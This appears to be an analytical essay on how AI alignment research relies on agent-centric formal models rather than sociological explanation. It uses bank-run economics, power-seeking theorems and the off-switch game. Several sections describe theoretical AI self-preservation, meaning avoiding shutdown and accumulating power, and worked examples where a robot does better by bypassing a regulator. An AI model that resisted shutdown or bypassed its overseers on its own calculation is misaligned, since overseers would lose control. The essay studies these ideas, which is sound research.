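# Agent-Centric Formal Models and Sociological Explanation in AI Alignment Research

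## How does explaining a disaster by agents differ from explaining it by institutions?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Much of its theory describes danger in terms of an agent, meaning a decision-maker that has goals, holds beliefs about the world and picks the actions it expects to serve those goals best. An *agent-centric formal model* is a mathematical model whose basic unit is such an agent. A *single-agent model* has only one agent and treats everything else, including other people, as its environment. Critics object that some disasters have no such agent at their centre. Markets, bureaucracies and arms races can produce results that none of the participants wanted. The usual account of such results is a *sociological explanation*, which traces an outcome to institutions, roles, norms, shared expectations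 and relations of power.

Both styles of explanation are much older than AI. The bank run is a good example for comparing them, because economists and sociologists have each written a classic account of it.

### A bank run in numbers

Banks lend to people who will repay over years. As Diamond (2007) explains in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, depositors can withdraw their money at any time, but the bank cannot sell its loans quickly at a high price.

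A hypothetical bank owes 100 depositors $100 each, or $10,000 in total. It has $2,000 in cash and $8,000 in loans. If the bank waits for its borrowers, they repay the full $8,000 plus, say, 10 percent interest, which goes to the depositors who left their money in. If the bank has to sell all the loans this week, it gets only $4,000 for them. Together with the cash, that makes $6,000, enough to repay 60 depositors. The bank is solvent, since its assets cover its debts, but it can't pay everybody at once.

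Suppose that 20 depositors need their money this week and the other 80 can wait. If only the 20 withdraw, the bank's cash covers them, the loans run their course and each of the 80 ends up with $110. A depositor who can wait, and who expects the others to wait, therefore does best by waiting too. If she expects everyone else to withdraw, she does better by joining the queue. At a random place in it she has a 60 percent chance of recovering her $100, whereas if she waits, the bank will have sold all its loans and she will get nothing. Both outcomes are what economists call Nash equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own choice, but the depositors collect $10,800 in total in the first and $6,000 in the second. Queuing becomes the better choice once she expects 27 others to withdraw, because the forced sales then leave about $99.45 for each person who waits. Twenty of those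 27 had to withdraw anyway, so seven withdrawals by people who could have waited are enough to start a run.

The general version comes from Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*. Their model has three dates. An investment made at the start returns R > 1 for each unit if it runs to the last date, but only the original unit if someone interrupts it at the middle date. At that middle date each depositor learns privately whether she needs to consume now or can wait. The bank promises a fixed sum, r₁, for each unit withdrawn early and serves people in order until its assets run out. Whenever r₁ is greater than 1, the bank has promised more than it could raise by stopping everything, and a run is an equilibrium alongside the good outcome. Setting r₁ = 1 would abolish runs, but such a bank would do nothing for depositors that they could not do by holding the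 investment themselves. The danger comes with the service. (In the $10,000 bank the shortfall comes from the discount on hurried sales instead; Diamond and Dybvig note that selling costs would leave their analysis the same.)

The model does not determine which of the two outcomes will occur. Diamond and Dybvig say this could depend on a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, a gloomy government forecast or even sunspots. Anything that leads depositors to expect a run will cause one, and that expectation comes from outside the model.

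The sociologist Robert K. Merton had started from the expectation thirty-five years earlier. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a fictional bank that is flourishing in 1932 until depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent. They queue to withdraw their money, and by the end of the next day the bank is insolvent. Merton builds on W. I. Thomas's maxim that "if men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." He defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as starting from a false "definition of the situation", meaning a shared reading of what is going on, which prompts new behaviour that makes it true.

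Merton asks how people came to expect a collapse, but his parable of the bank run doesn't really answer this, since the queue has already formed when the story opens. He explains much more about his main subject, racial discrimination. After the First World War, white trade unionists regarded Black workers as natural strikebreakers and kept them out of the unions. Thousands of the excluded workers, short of other work, took jobs from employers whose own workers were on strike, and the unionists pointed to this as proof. This account shows where the expectation came from and that the group holding it had the power to impose it. Merton reports that the strikebreaking virtually disappeared where unions later admitted Black workers. A game theorist could probably model this as one equilibrium among several, like the bank run, but explaining why Black workers were the ones excluded would still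 require an account of history and power.

The two accounts agree on the remedy for bank runs. If the bank above announces that it will close its window after 20 withdrawals, the other 80 depositors know their $110 is safe and have no reason to queue. This works badly when the bank cannot predict how many people will need cash, because if 25 do, five go without. Government deposit insurance works in that case too, and Diamond and Dybvig show that when the number is predictable the guarantee costs nothing, because it prevents the run that would trigger a payout. Merton reports that an average of 2,276 American banks a year suspended operations in the four years around the crash of 1929, compared with 28 a year in the twelve years after Congress set up federal deposit insurance and passed other banking laws. The comparison is crude, because insurance was not the only new law and some 9,100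 suspensions in four years had presumably removed many of the weakest banks. Still, the model gives a reason to expect such a fall.

### Three distinctions that people run together

Complaints about "agent models" often treat three separate features of an explanation as one. The first two are whether it is in mathematics or prose, and whether it has one decision-maker or several. The third is whether it explains the outcome by the aims and beliefs of individuals, or by rules, positions and proportions that would produce much the same result with different people. The number of decision-makers matters mainly for explanations by individuals, so there are six combinations.

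| What does the explaining | In mathematics | In prose |
|---|---|---|
| One individual | A lone depositor weighs a fixed chance of a run | A newspaper blames a bank's failure on its reckless president |
| Many individuals | Diamond and Dybvig's depositors respond to one another | Friedrich Hayek's walkers wear a path through a wood |
| Structure | The crime rate falls with the share of young men in the population | Merton's union rules push excluded workers into strikebreaking |

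A single-agent model leaves out how other people's decisions produce the outcome, as the example of the lone depositor shows. If the depositor estimates the chance of a full run as p, waiting is worth 110(1 − p) dollars to her and withdrawing is worth 100(1 − p) + 60p, so she should wait as long as p is below one in seven. The arithmetic is correct, but it treats p as independent of what depositors decide, and the other depositors are making the same calculation. If a rumour raises everybody's estimate from 10 percent to 20, everybody who could have waited withdraws, which makes the run certain. Adding the other depositors to the model as decision-makers fixes this, and the model remains just as mathematical and individualist.

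A mathematical explanation can also leave out decision-makers. Violent crime in the United States fell steeply in the 1990s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* considers what would follow if statisticians traced the fall to a shrinking number of young men. If a steady percentage of each age group commits crimes, fewer young men means less crime, regardless of what any criminal was thinking. Hayek's explanation of how a path forms, by contrast, uses individuals and no equations. Each walker takes the easiest way through and treads it down a little, which makes it easier for the next, until there is a path that no one planned. A critic may therefore want less mathematics without needing more sociology, or the reverse.

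### Must explanation end with individuals?

*Methodological individualism* is the rule that social scientists must explain social outcomes by what individuals want, believe and do. Max Weber introduced it as a precept for sociology in 1922. Steven Lukes, a critic of the rule, writes in *Methodological Individualism* that its adherents reject any explanation, or at least refuse to call it final, unless it consists wholly of facts about individuals. The rule still allows individuals to have thoroughly social motives, as Weber's can.

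Weber's reason for the rule was that we can understand an action by grasping its motive, and we can understand nothing else in social life that way. In Hayek's example, an economist might notice that the price of wheat moves with the date of the first frost, but would not understand why without thinking of farmers with less to sell and buyers competing for it. J. W. N. Watkins granted that explanations without individuals could be true and useful, but he called them "half-way" and reserved "rock-bottom" for explanations in terms of individuals.

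I think Jon Elster's argument from the 1980s is the strongest. Marxists had claimed that capitalists keep a reserve of unemployed workers to hold wages down. But a firm that could profit from one more worker has every reason to hire, since most of the benefit of low wages goes to its rivals. A class can have an interest that none of its members has a reason to serve, and a theorist who never looks at the members will miss this.

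On the other side, hardly anyone now holds that individuals explain nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences*, most opponents of methodological individualism claim only that some explanations by social facts are indispensable. Maurice Mandelbaum argued in 1955 that nobody can define a bank teller without mentioning banks, or a bank without mentioning legal tender and contracts. Few later writers have relied on this argument, which concerns only meaning. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit offered a better one, using the example of crime that rises because unemployment rose. A list of the particular people who lost their jobs and turned to theft would be accurate, but it would omit the important fact that others in the same position would have stolen if those people had stayed honest. Christian List and Kai Spiekermann made the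 condition precise. They argued that a social property is the cause to cite when it can exist through many different arrangements of individuals and has the same effect under all of them.

The bank run partly supports each kind of explanation. Identifying the seven nervous depositors would explain very little, because another seven would have sunk the bank just as well, and the mismatch between deposits and loans stays constant when the people change. But it took a model of individual choices to show why that mismatch is dangerous. All 100 depositors shared an interest in the bank's survival, and anyone who reasoned from that interest alone would have predicted no run.

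### Accident, misuse and structure

The political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe brought this way of thinking to AI policy in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Analysts at the time mostly divided the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody uses a system for harmful ends, and accident, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, the culprit or the malfunction. They add *structural risk*, which comes from the situation in which actors find themselves. To identify it, they ask whether the danger would drop if one agent behaved differently. In a structural case it would stay roughly the same, much as removing one skier does little to prevent an avalanche on a slope that is ready to slide.

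Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize fast and completely or not at all, and on one reading this helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though the trains worked as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. AI might have a similar effect, for example by making hidden nuclear forces easier to track, which would give even defensive states a reason to strike early.

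The situation also shapes the technology. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had disabled the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would compare badly with competitors' cars, and because they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. By the authors' own test, this is a weaker case than the railways, since an engineer who left the emergency brake enabled might have prevented the death. But it shows that one event can be an accident and also have structural causes. It is therefore more useful to ask what structural causes any disaster had than to treat *structural* as a third category of disaster. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later commentary, accepts that a category reserved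 for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries.

In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah takes "structural" to suggest that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. That is too strict for many relevant cases, where plenty of people were careless or greedy. A *diffuse failure* is a bad outcome that many actors and arrangements produce together and that none of the actors aimed at, though some of them may deserve blame. The bank run is an example, because the depositors all wanted their money and none wanted the bank to fail. Andrew Critch's "robust agent-agnostic processes", which continue regardless of which agents carry out their steps, may also be examples, as may *gradual disempowerment*, the slow loss of human influence as economies, states and cultures come to need people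 less.

Critics of alignment research claim that the field preferred agent-centric formal models and that this preference made diffuse failures hard to state or study. Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, assert something close to both claims. They write that the dominant way of analysing and building AI systems takes the individual agent as its fundamental unit, and that the social forces which shape values are largely invisible at that level. They cite a handful of papers, including one that recasts the fit between AI and institutions as a problem between a principal (the person or body on whose behalf an agent is supposed to act) and its agent. These examples illustrate the preference but don't measure how common it was. The second claim is harder to establish because it is causal, and because Diamond and Dybvig's model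 of bank runs already counts against its simplest version. They stated a diffuse failure exactly, using only rational agents and algebra.

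## What do single-agent models of AI risk say, and where does society appear in them?

The formal models behind early arguments about AI risk mostly have a single optimizer, a machine, whereas Diamond and Dybvig's model of bank runs gives every depositor a decision to make. The AI models represent people as a probability, as part of "the environment", or as one player called "the human", and each of these choices assumes something about how people behave.

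### Expected utility and the coherence argument

An agent in these models has a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The agent picks the action with the highest *expected utility*, which is the sum of those numbers weighted by each outcome's probability given the action. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) extends this to a sequence of choices, represented as a tree. The agent chooses the branch at some forks, chance determines it at others with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in one of a finite set of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent does at every fork where it has a choice, so choosing a strategy amounts to choosing a lottery over outcomes. The agent can have any goal in this setup, such as making paperclips or improving human welfare.

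The decision tree represents other people as chance forks. A delivery robot's tree treats a thief, an absent customer and a thunderstorm alike, as probabilities of losing the parcel. The modeller can set different odds after different moves, so that customers complain more often after a late delivery, but the modeller has to supply those odds and the tree doesn't explain them. The lone depositor's estimate of the chance of a bank run had the same problem.

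The *coherence argument* is one reason to expect machines to behave like this. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent for each swap it likes. If it starts with C, it pays to get B, pays again to get A, and pays a third time to get C back, so it ends up where it started but three cents poorer. An expected-utility maximizer can't lose money this way because it ranks options by a single number, so its preferences can't form a cycle. Tarsney credits the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with the general claim that agents that do not maximize expected utility are open to sure losses, and that any process that optimizes them will penalize those losses until they disappear. A sufficiently optimized agent would then look like an expected-utility maximizer.

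Tarsney is sceptical of this argument, though he adopts expected utility as the standard assumption in the field. One weakness is that the argument implicitly depends on other people. The agent loses its three cents only if somebody offers all three swaps, and an agent that foresaw this could refuse the first. Many people with inconsistent preferences never meet anyone who exploits them. Similarly, training can only remove losses that occur during training.

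### Why most goals would favour survival and resources

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that machines with very different goals would develop similar drives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea, now called *instrumental convergence*, in a 2012 paper and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A machine whose goal is to fetch coffee and one whose goal is to make paperclips both fail if someone switches them off. Both also do better with more resources and information, and both have a reason to stop anyone from changing their goals. Tarsney groups nearly all of these drives under the heading of power.

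Tarsney sets out the further premises needed to get from there to catastrophe. One is that a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal (Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*). Another is that developers would find it hard to be confident, before deployment, that training had produced the goals they intended. The third is that a superhuman agent that wanted power would be disastrous for people, perhaps because it would succeed in getting it.

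Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the problem starts earlier, with Bostrom's definition, which goes from the claim that power would help with many goals to the claim that many agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Someone can also want a salary without wanting to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe requires agents that would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity, and Thorstad finds that the main arguments don't establish this.

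People don't rob banks partly because of scruples and partly because there are guards and police. Bostrom's definition has no symbol for guards or police, who are instead part of the "wide range of situations" in which power is supposed to be useful. Whether taking resources serves a goal depends on who else owns and defends those resources.

Tarsney considers an agent whose goals are drawn at random. He proves that if one option leaves open everything a second option does, and more, the agent is at least as likely to choose the first as the second, but also that many pairs of options have no such ranking. An agent that is happy with most outcomes wants protection against the few terrible ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance at the few it likes, so they value different kinds of power. The ranking becomes clear when near-absolute power is within reach, since it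 helps with almost any goal. In what Tarsney calls a "complex multipolar world", where nobody can hope for absolute power and seeking it is risky, instrumental convergence may predict little. The prediction therefore depends on how other people and organizations share power, which the modeller has to settle before drawing the tree.

He also leaves open whether one agent's power reduces another's. If a group of friends orders pizza and each would give way to any suggestion, they all have absolute power over the toppings at once. People compete for power once they want different things and won't defer, so a model meant to show humans losing power has to include what the humans want and how they respond.

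### The power-seeking theorem

Some AI researchers dismissed the worry about power-seeking as a projection of human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to settle the point with a proof, which they presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021. (One of the five was Andrew Critch, of the "robust agent-agnostic processes".)

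Their setting is a *Markov decision process*. It has a finite set of states S, a set of actions A and a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the agent's action. A reward function R assigns each state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. A policy selects an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most discounted reward.

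In their main example the agent can enter a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or a room on the right with two states. In that room it can stay in either state or move between them. Turner and colleagues define the agent's power in a state as the average, over possible reward functions, of how well it could do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the value of the optimal policy. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The shutdown state then has a power of 1/2, because the agent can receive only that state's reward. A state in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws, because the agent can settle in whichever state has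 the higher reward.

These numbers depend on the distribution of rewards, and an agent rewarded only for being off would go straight to shutdown. So Turner and colleagues ask what happens under *most* reward functions. They define "most" by taking any reward function and counting the ways to shuffle its rewards among the states. Suppose an agent can come to rest in the shutdown state or in either of two others, and the rewards are 1, 2 and 3. The rewards can be assigned in six ways, and shutdown gets the 3 in two of them. In the other four, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward avoids shutdown. With 99 other such states and no ties, it would avoid shutdown in 99 percent of the shuffles.

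The main theorem generalizes this count by comparing sets of long-run behaviour patterns that an agent can settle into. Suppose one set, D, contains a copy of another, D′, so that swapping pairs of states turns D′ into part of D. Suppose also that neither set shares any states with the remaining patterns that could be uniquely best for some reward function. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its shuffles make it optimal to end up in D as in D′. In many environments, it follows that at least as many shuffles make it optimal to avoid shutdown as to accept it, because shutdown is a single state with no way out. In Pac-Man, for instance, an agent about to run into a ghost can settle into thousands of patterns if it turns away, but only the "game over" screen if it doesn't.

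The theorem applies only to an agent that follows an optimal policy in a finite world whose state it can fully observe, and this version also assumes that the agent maximizes only its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues point out that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later extended the result beyond optimal policies to a wide range of decision procedures that someone could redirect towards different outcomes.

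Society is part of the transition function T, the rule that turns one state into the next. T includes the engineers who might switch the machine off, their employer, the employer's rivals and the courts. Turner and colleagues keep T fixed while they shuffle the machine's rewards among states. People in the model can therefore respond to what the machine has done, if the state records it, but their response doesn't depend on whether the machine is rewarded for helping or harming them. Real organizations go to great trouble to tell good intentions from bad ones, which is why banks check borrowers and employers interview applicants.

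The theorem also leaves out the people who choose the reward function. Companies decide which goals to train for, and customers and investors influence them, so some shuffles of the reward function are much likelier than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward. Thorstad makes this into an objection. He would be a robber if he swapped the values he puts on helping an old lady across the street and robbing her, but his upbringing made that swap unlikely. The theorem includes no training or upbringing, so it cannot show that a machine could easily have had other goals. Thorstad supports his optimism about training partly by asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It declined, but a chatbot's answer is weak evidence about what an agent will do when it pursues a goal.

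His other objection is harder to dismiss. It replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large cluster of harmless states in which the machine counts sheep and from which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same mathematics implies that most shuffles favour going there, so engineers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. A sensible machine would presumably treat the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then the number of states was also a poor guide to its behaviour in the original example.

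Even if the theorem applied, it would not show that the machine harms anybody. Turner and colleagues conjecture that a sufficiently patient agent would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they do not yet formally understand when, or whether, power-seeking policies disempower other agents.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) represents the human explicitly, as H. A robot, R, can take an action worth U_a to H. It can act immediately, bypassing her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the off switch. R's objective is to do what is best for H, but it is uncertain about U_a. The game has two players, but the paper mostly fixes H's behaviour in advance and works out R's best response.

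Suppose the action is worth +4 or −6 to H, with equal odds. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 on average, so the robot would do better to switch itself off. But if H knows the value, she will allow the good action and stop the bad one. Deferring to her is then worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 on average, so the robot leaves the switch alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write H's behaviour as a function π, the probability that she allows an action of a given value. The robot's incentive to defer is

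Δ = E[π(U_a) × U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0}

which is 2 − 0 = 2 in this example. They prove that Δ is never negative if H is rational, and that it is positive whenever R thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot's uncertainty is essential. If it is certain that the action is worth 4, and H would stop it by mistake one time in a hundred, deferring is worth only 3.96 and the robot goes ahead without asking.

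The result also depends on the assumption that H responds to the value of the action. If she is an ordinary part of the environment and allows the action with a fixed probability p whatever its value, her decision carries no information about that value. Deferring is then worth −p, and the robot prefers to switch itself off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the division of knowledge explicit by adding a first move in which "Nature" fixes the value of the action, which the human sees but the robot does not.

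### When "the human" is a board or a regulator

According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, H and R could at the extreme represent the whole human race and all AI systems. Humanity would then need a single utility function and a single decision about whether to use the switch. A company board or a regulator is a more realistic candidate for H, and the formula applies to either once somebody specifies how it decides. With the same +4 and −6, acting is still worth −1 and switching off is worth 0.

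| Who holds the switch | How they decide | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| A person who knows the value | Allows only the good action | 2 |
| A "noisily rational" person | Errs mostly when little is at stake | 1.62 |
| A regulator whose test is right 70 percent of the time | Follows the test | 0.5 |
| A regulator whose test is right 60 percent of the time | Follows the test | 0 |
| A board that stops one harmful action in three | Allows every good action | 0 |
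| A board under heavy competitive pressure | Allows everything | −1 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse only one kind of fallible human in detail, the "noisily rational" person. She allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U_a/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 2, as in the table, she allows the harmful action less than 5 percent of the time, because her mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. No value of β can represent a board under competitive pressure, which errs only towards approval and may do so most often when a great deal of money is involved.

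A regulator with little information causes a different problem. Suppose the payoffs are +6 and −4 with equal probability, so that acting without permission is worth 1 on average. If the regulator follows a test that is right 55 percent of the time, deferring is worth only 0.75, and the robot does better to bypass the regulator. (A regulator who knew how weak the test was would ignore it and approve everything, which would leave the robot indifferent.) Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this kind of conclusion in their own example of a self-driving car carrying a toddler, where giving the passenger an off switch would be irresponsible. The conclusion is harder to accept when the robot would be bypassing a public authority. People generally think they should obey a regulator because it has the legal right to decide, and its accuracy is only part of the reason they gave it that right.

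A further question is whom the robot serves. Suppose the board counts stopping the project as a loss of 8 because it would hand a market to a rival. Compared with stopping, going ahead is then worth 12 to the board if the action is good for the public and 2 if it is harmful, so the board approves it in either case. A robot built to serve the board loses nothing by deferring, the off switch stays connected, and the board acts rationally by its own standards, so the theorem holds. The public still loses 1 on average. This is a small diffuse failure, since neither the board nor the robot aimed at the loss.

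The game can describe this outcome, but the 8 is an assumed input. It comes from rival companies whose boards face the same choice, and it would shrink if they all held back. To derive it, a modeller would need to include several boards that respond to one another.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues come close to this issue when they add a designer, who decides how uncertain the robot should be. Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer but lowers the value it produces for customers, and the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. They advise designers to represent the uncertainty accurately. The model doesn't include competitors, who would give a designer an obvious reason to make the robot defer too little.

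### The case for simple models

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew their game left a lot out. They kept it as simple as they could while still getting qualitative results they expected to generalize, and they compared it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, another simple model that represents many complicated situations. They named a second human as one possible addition.

A formal model was worth building because the debate about off switches had relied largely on informal arguments. Some people held that a machine would not resist being switched off unless someone programmed it to preserve itself, while Omohundro's argument implied that nearly any goal would make it resist. The off-switch game shows that both views are incomplete, because whether the machine resists depends on how sure it is of its goal and how well the person at the switch chooses.

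Turner and colleagues wanted to reason about future agents whose details nobody knew. They derived the tendency to avoid shutdown from the layout of the environment, without assuming a particular reward function or any human-like instinct. They also used the model to check that they had not merely defined power as whatever optimal agents seek. In one small environment, the move towards more power is optimal with a probability of only one third, because it is a detour. Since they stated every assumption, Thorstad could build Dreamland inside their own model, a kind of refutation that is much harder to make against a verbal argument.

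Thorstad concludes that such arguments establish little without substantive assumptions about what agents want and how they learn. A similar point applies to people. Nobody in 2016 could describe the AI systems of 2026, so ignorance of the details was a sound reason to keep R abstract. It was a weaker reason to keep H abstract, because social scientists had already studied boards and regulators for decades.

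### How much current research still uses these models

Research of this kind now makes up very little of published AI safety work. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations, the most theoretical group in its classification, fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025, while work on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18 percent to 60 percent. The 2020 percentages may rest on very few papers, since they are consistent with a total of 34, six of them on agent foundations. *Whose Safety?* warns that shares are unstable for years with fewer than 50 papers. The count could also miss theory posted on forums. But even a large error would leave agent foundations a small part of the field in 2025.

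A wider definition of theory gives a higher number. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reports that about 10 percent of the papers it reviewed present theoretical algorithms with analytical proofs, often without experiments. That category includes proofs about any algorithm, not only those about power-seeking agents. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) place instrumental convergence in a body of non-empirical research, alongside two bodies of empirical work on understanding current AI systems and on preventing harm from them.

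The move towards experiments did not make institutions a research priority, at least at AI companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It finds that research on model alignment and on testing and evaluation accelerated markedly, while policy and governance stayed a low priority for corporate researchers.

Utility maximization survives as part of the training process. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the language model to score highly on those predictions. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and judged that 87 percent of them use utility maximization, explicitly or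 implicitly. They found the papers by following citations to four well-known works on training with human preferences, where maximizing a reward is built into the method, so the figure doesn't represent safety research as a whole. Training a model to score well also involves a much weaker assumption than Omohundro's or Bostrom's, because it doesn't imply that the finished system will pursue a goal of its own in the world.

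In these papers the raters take the place of "the human". Smart and colleagues found that 91 percent of the papers do not refer to any specific group whose values the AI should follow, and only 29 of the 94 give the number of raters. They report that most papers treat values as belonging to individuals, but this finding is shaky because their annotators agreed on that question only 61 percent of the time. The OpenAI researchers who used the method to train GPT-3 to follow instructions were unusually open about who the humans were. They wrote that they had aligned it to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

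## How did agent models become the default, and how little social science was used?

Few AI safety researchers now write proofs about optimal agents, but many still use the vocabulary of those proofs, describing a system by its goals, its incentives and the drives it would share with other systems. The vocabulary comes from AI textbooks and a small group of writers who worked mostly outside computer science departments.

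### From the textbook to the forums

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), the standard university textbook, presents its subject as the design of rational agents, which pick whatever action they expect to score best on a performance measure. In one example, the designer of an automated taxi lists its sensors, controls, goals (such as a safe, fast, legal and profitable trip) and environment, which includes pedestrians, other traffic and customers. This approach is useful for designing a taxi but not for explaining why a city came to depend on taxis.

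Smart and colleagues say that idealized agents have been central to AI for decades. They trace the idea to economics, where theorists infer what people value from their choices.

Russell brought the rational agent into safety research. He co-wrote the off-switch game, and in 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes how AI safety replaced the aim of building optimal systems with that of building "provably beneficial" ones. This changed the standard of success, but researchers still studied a machine pursuing an objective.

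A separate group had been working on the problem outside universities. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to prepare for a "technological singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence. MIRI's 2014 research agenda was mostly about ideal reasoners. It covered questions such as how an agent should decide when others can predict its decision, and how it could trust a successor smarter than itself. A practical reason for this focus was that nobody had a superhuman machine to experiment on, but anyone with enough mathematics could work on a description of a perfect reasoner. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many of today's prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writings, including a Harry Potter fan fiction, led them into the field.

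Nick Bostrom brought these ideas to a wider audience, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* influenced where donors gave. Much of the field's funding comes from *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each dollar or hour. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, follow the reasoning of one of its leading funders, Holden Karnofsky. In 2011 he declined to recommend a grant to MIRI, partly because few people qualified to judge its work had endorsed it. By 2016, after Bostrom's book and an open letter on AI, he had changed his mind. He thought that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on risks from advanced AI, and that nobody he knew of had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. Open Philanthropy, the foundation he led, directed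 $14 million to MIRI and $30 million to OpenAI between 2016 and 2023.

Karnofsky was probably right that no established field could predict how a superhuman machine would behave. But sociologists had spent decades studying how organizations handle dangerous technology. A funder would have had good reason to consult them if he thought the danger came from the companies building the machine, but little reason if he thought it came from the machine's goals.

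Taillandier and her co-authors also show that effective altruists trusted non-specialists in other fields. Specialists in tropical medicine had coined the label "neglected" for a group of diseases that received less money than HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Max Dalton, an effective altruist with a degree in philosophy, politics and economics and no experience of these diseases, classed those three as neglected too, because they were also underfunded compared with other illnesses. One interviewee said that none of the main advocates for the movement's causes had a professional background in them. If effective altruists were willing to overrule specialists in tropical medicine, decision theory may have less to do with the absence of sociologists from AI safety than critics suppose.

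For AI, this research draws on two sets of interviews. Taillandier conducted 46 interviews between 2016 and 2021 for a history of transhumanism, the movement to extend human abilities through technology. The other 15 were later interviews about AI safety. Such interviews are a good way to learn how funders and researchers justified their choices, but they don't show how common a view was in the field.

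In 2016 the machine-learning researchers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), credit it with turning the philosophers' worries into a technical agenda. It listed five problems:

- harmful side effects
- reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted
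- the supervision of systems whose work people cannot fully check
- safe exploration
- reliable behaviour in conditions unlike those of training

An engineer can study each of these with an ordinary experiment on one system. This helps explain why researchers still treated the individual machine as the thing that succeeds or fails after they dropped the decision theory.

Many researchers published on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky started, and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Transformer reports that membership of the Alignment Forum requires "significant trust" from existing members, and that working on alignment professionally is not enough. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor now at Montreal, listed the reasons that researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at machine-learning conferences. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already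 worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Transformer praises the forums for quick and detailed discussion, but it also includes the idea that AIs will be "rational agents" among the unsubstantiated claims LessWrong has historically endorsed. An economist or a sociologist might have questioned that assumption, but few of them were reading. (Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy under its new name, Coefficient Giving, so this is partly criticism from inside the network.)

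A survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), suggests that AI safety's theoretical vocabulary had not spread far beyond the field. Safety researchers broadly accepted instrumental convergence, but most respondents were unfamiliar with it. Only 9 percent of the sample, about ten people, worked in AI safety, so the survey is weak evidence of what safety researchers believe. It is better evidence about the academics, who made up two thirds of the sample and had rarely heard the theoretical terms.

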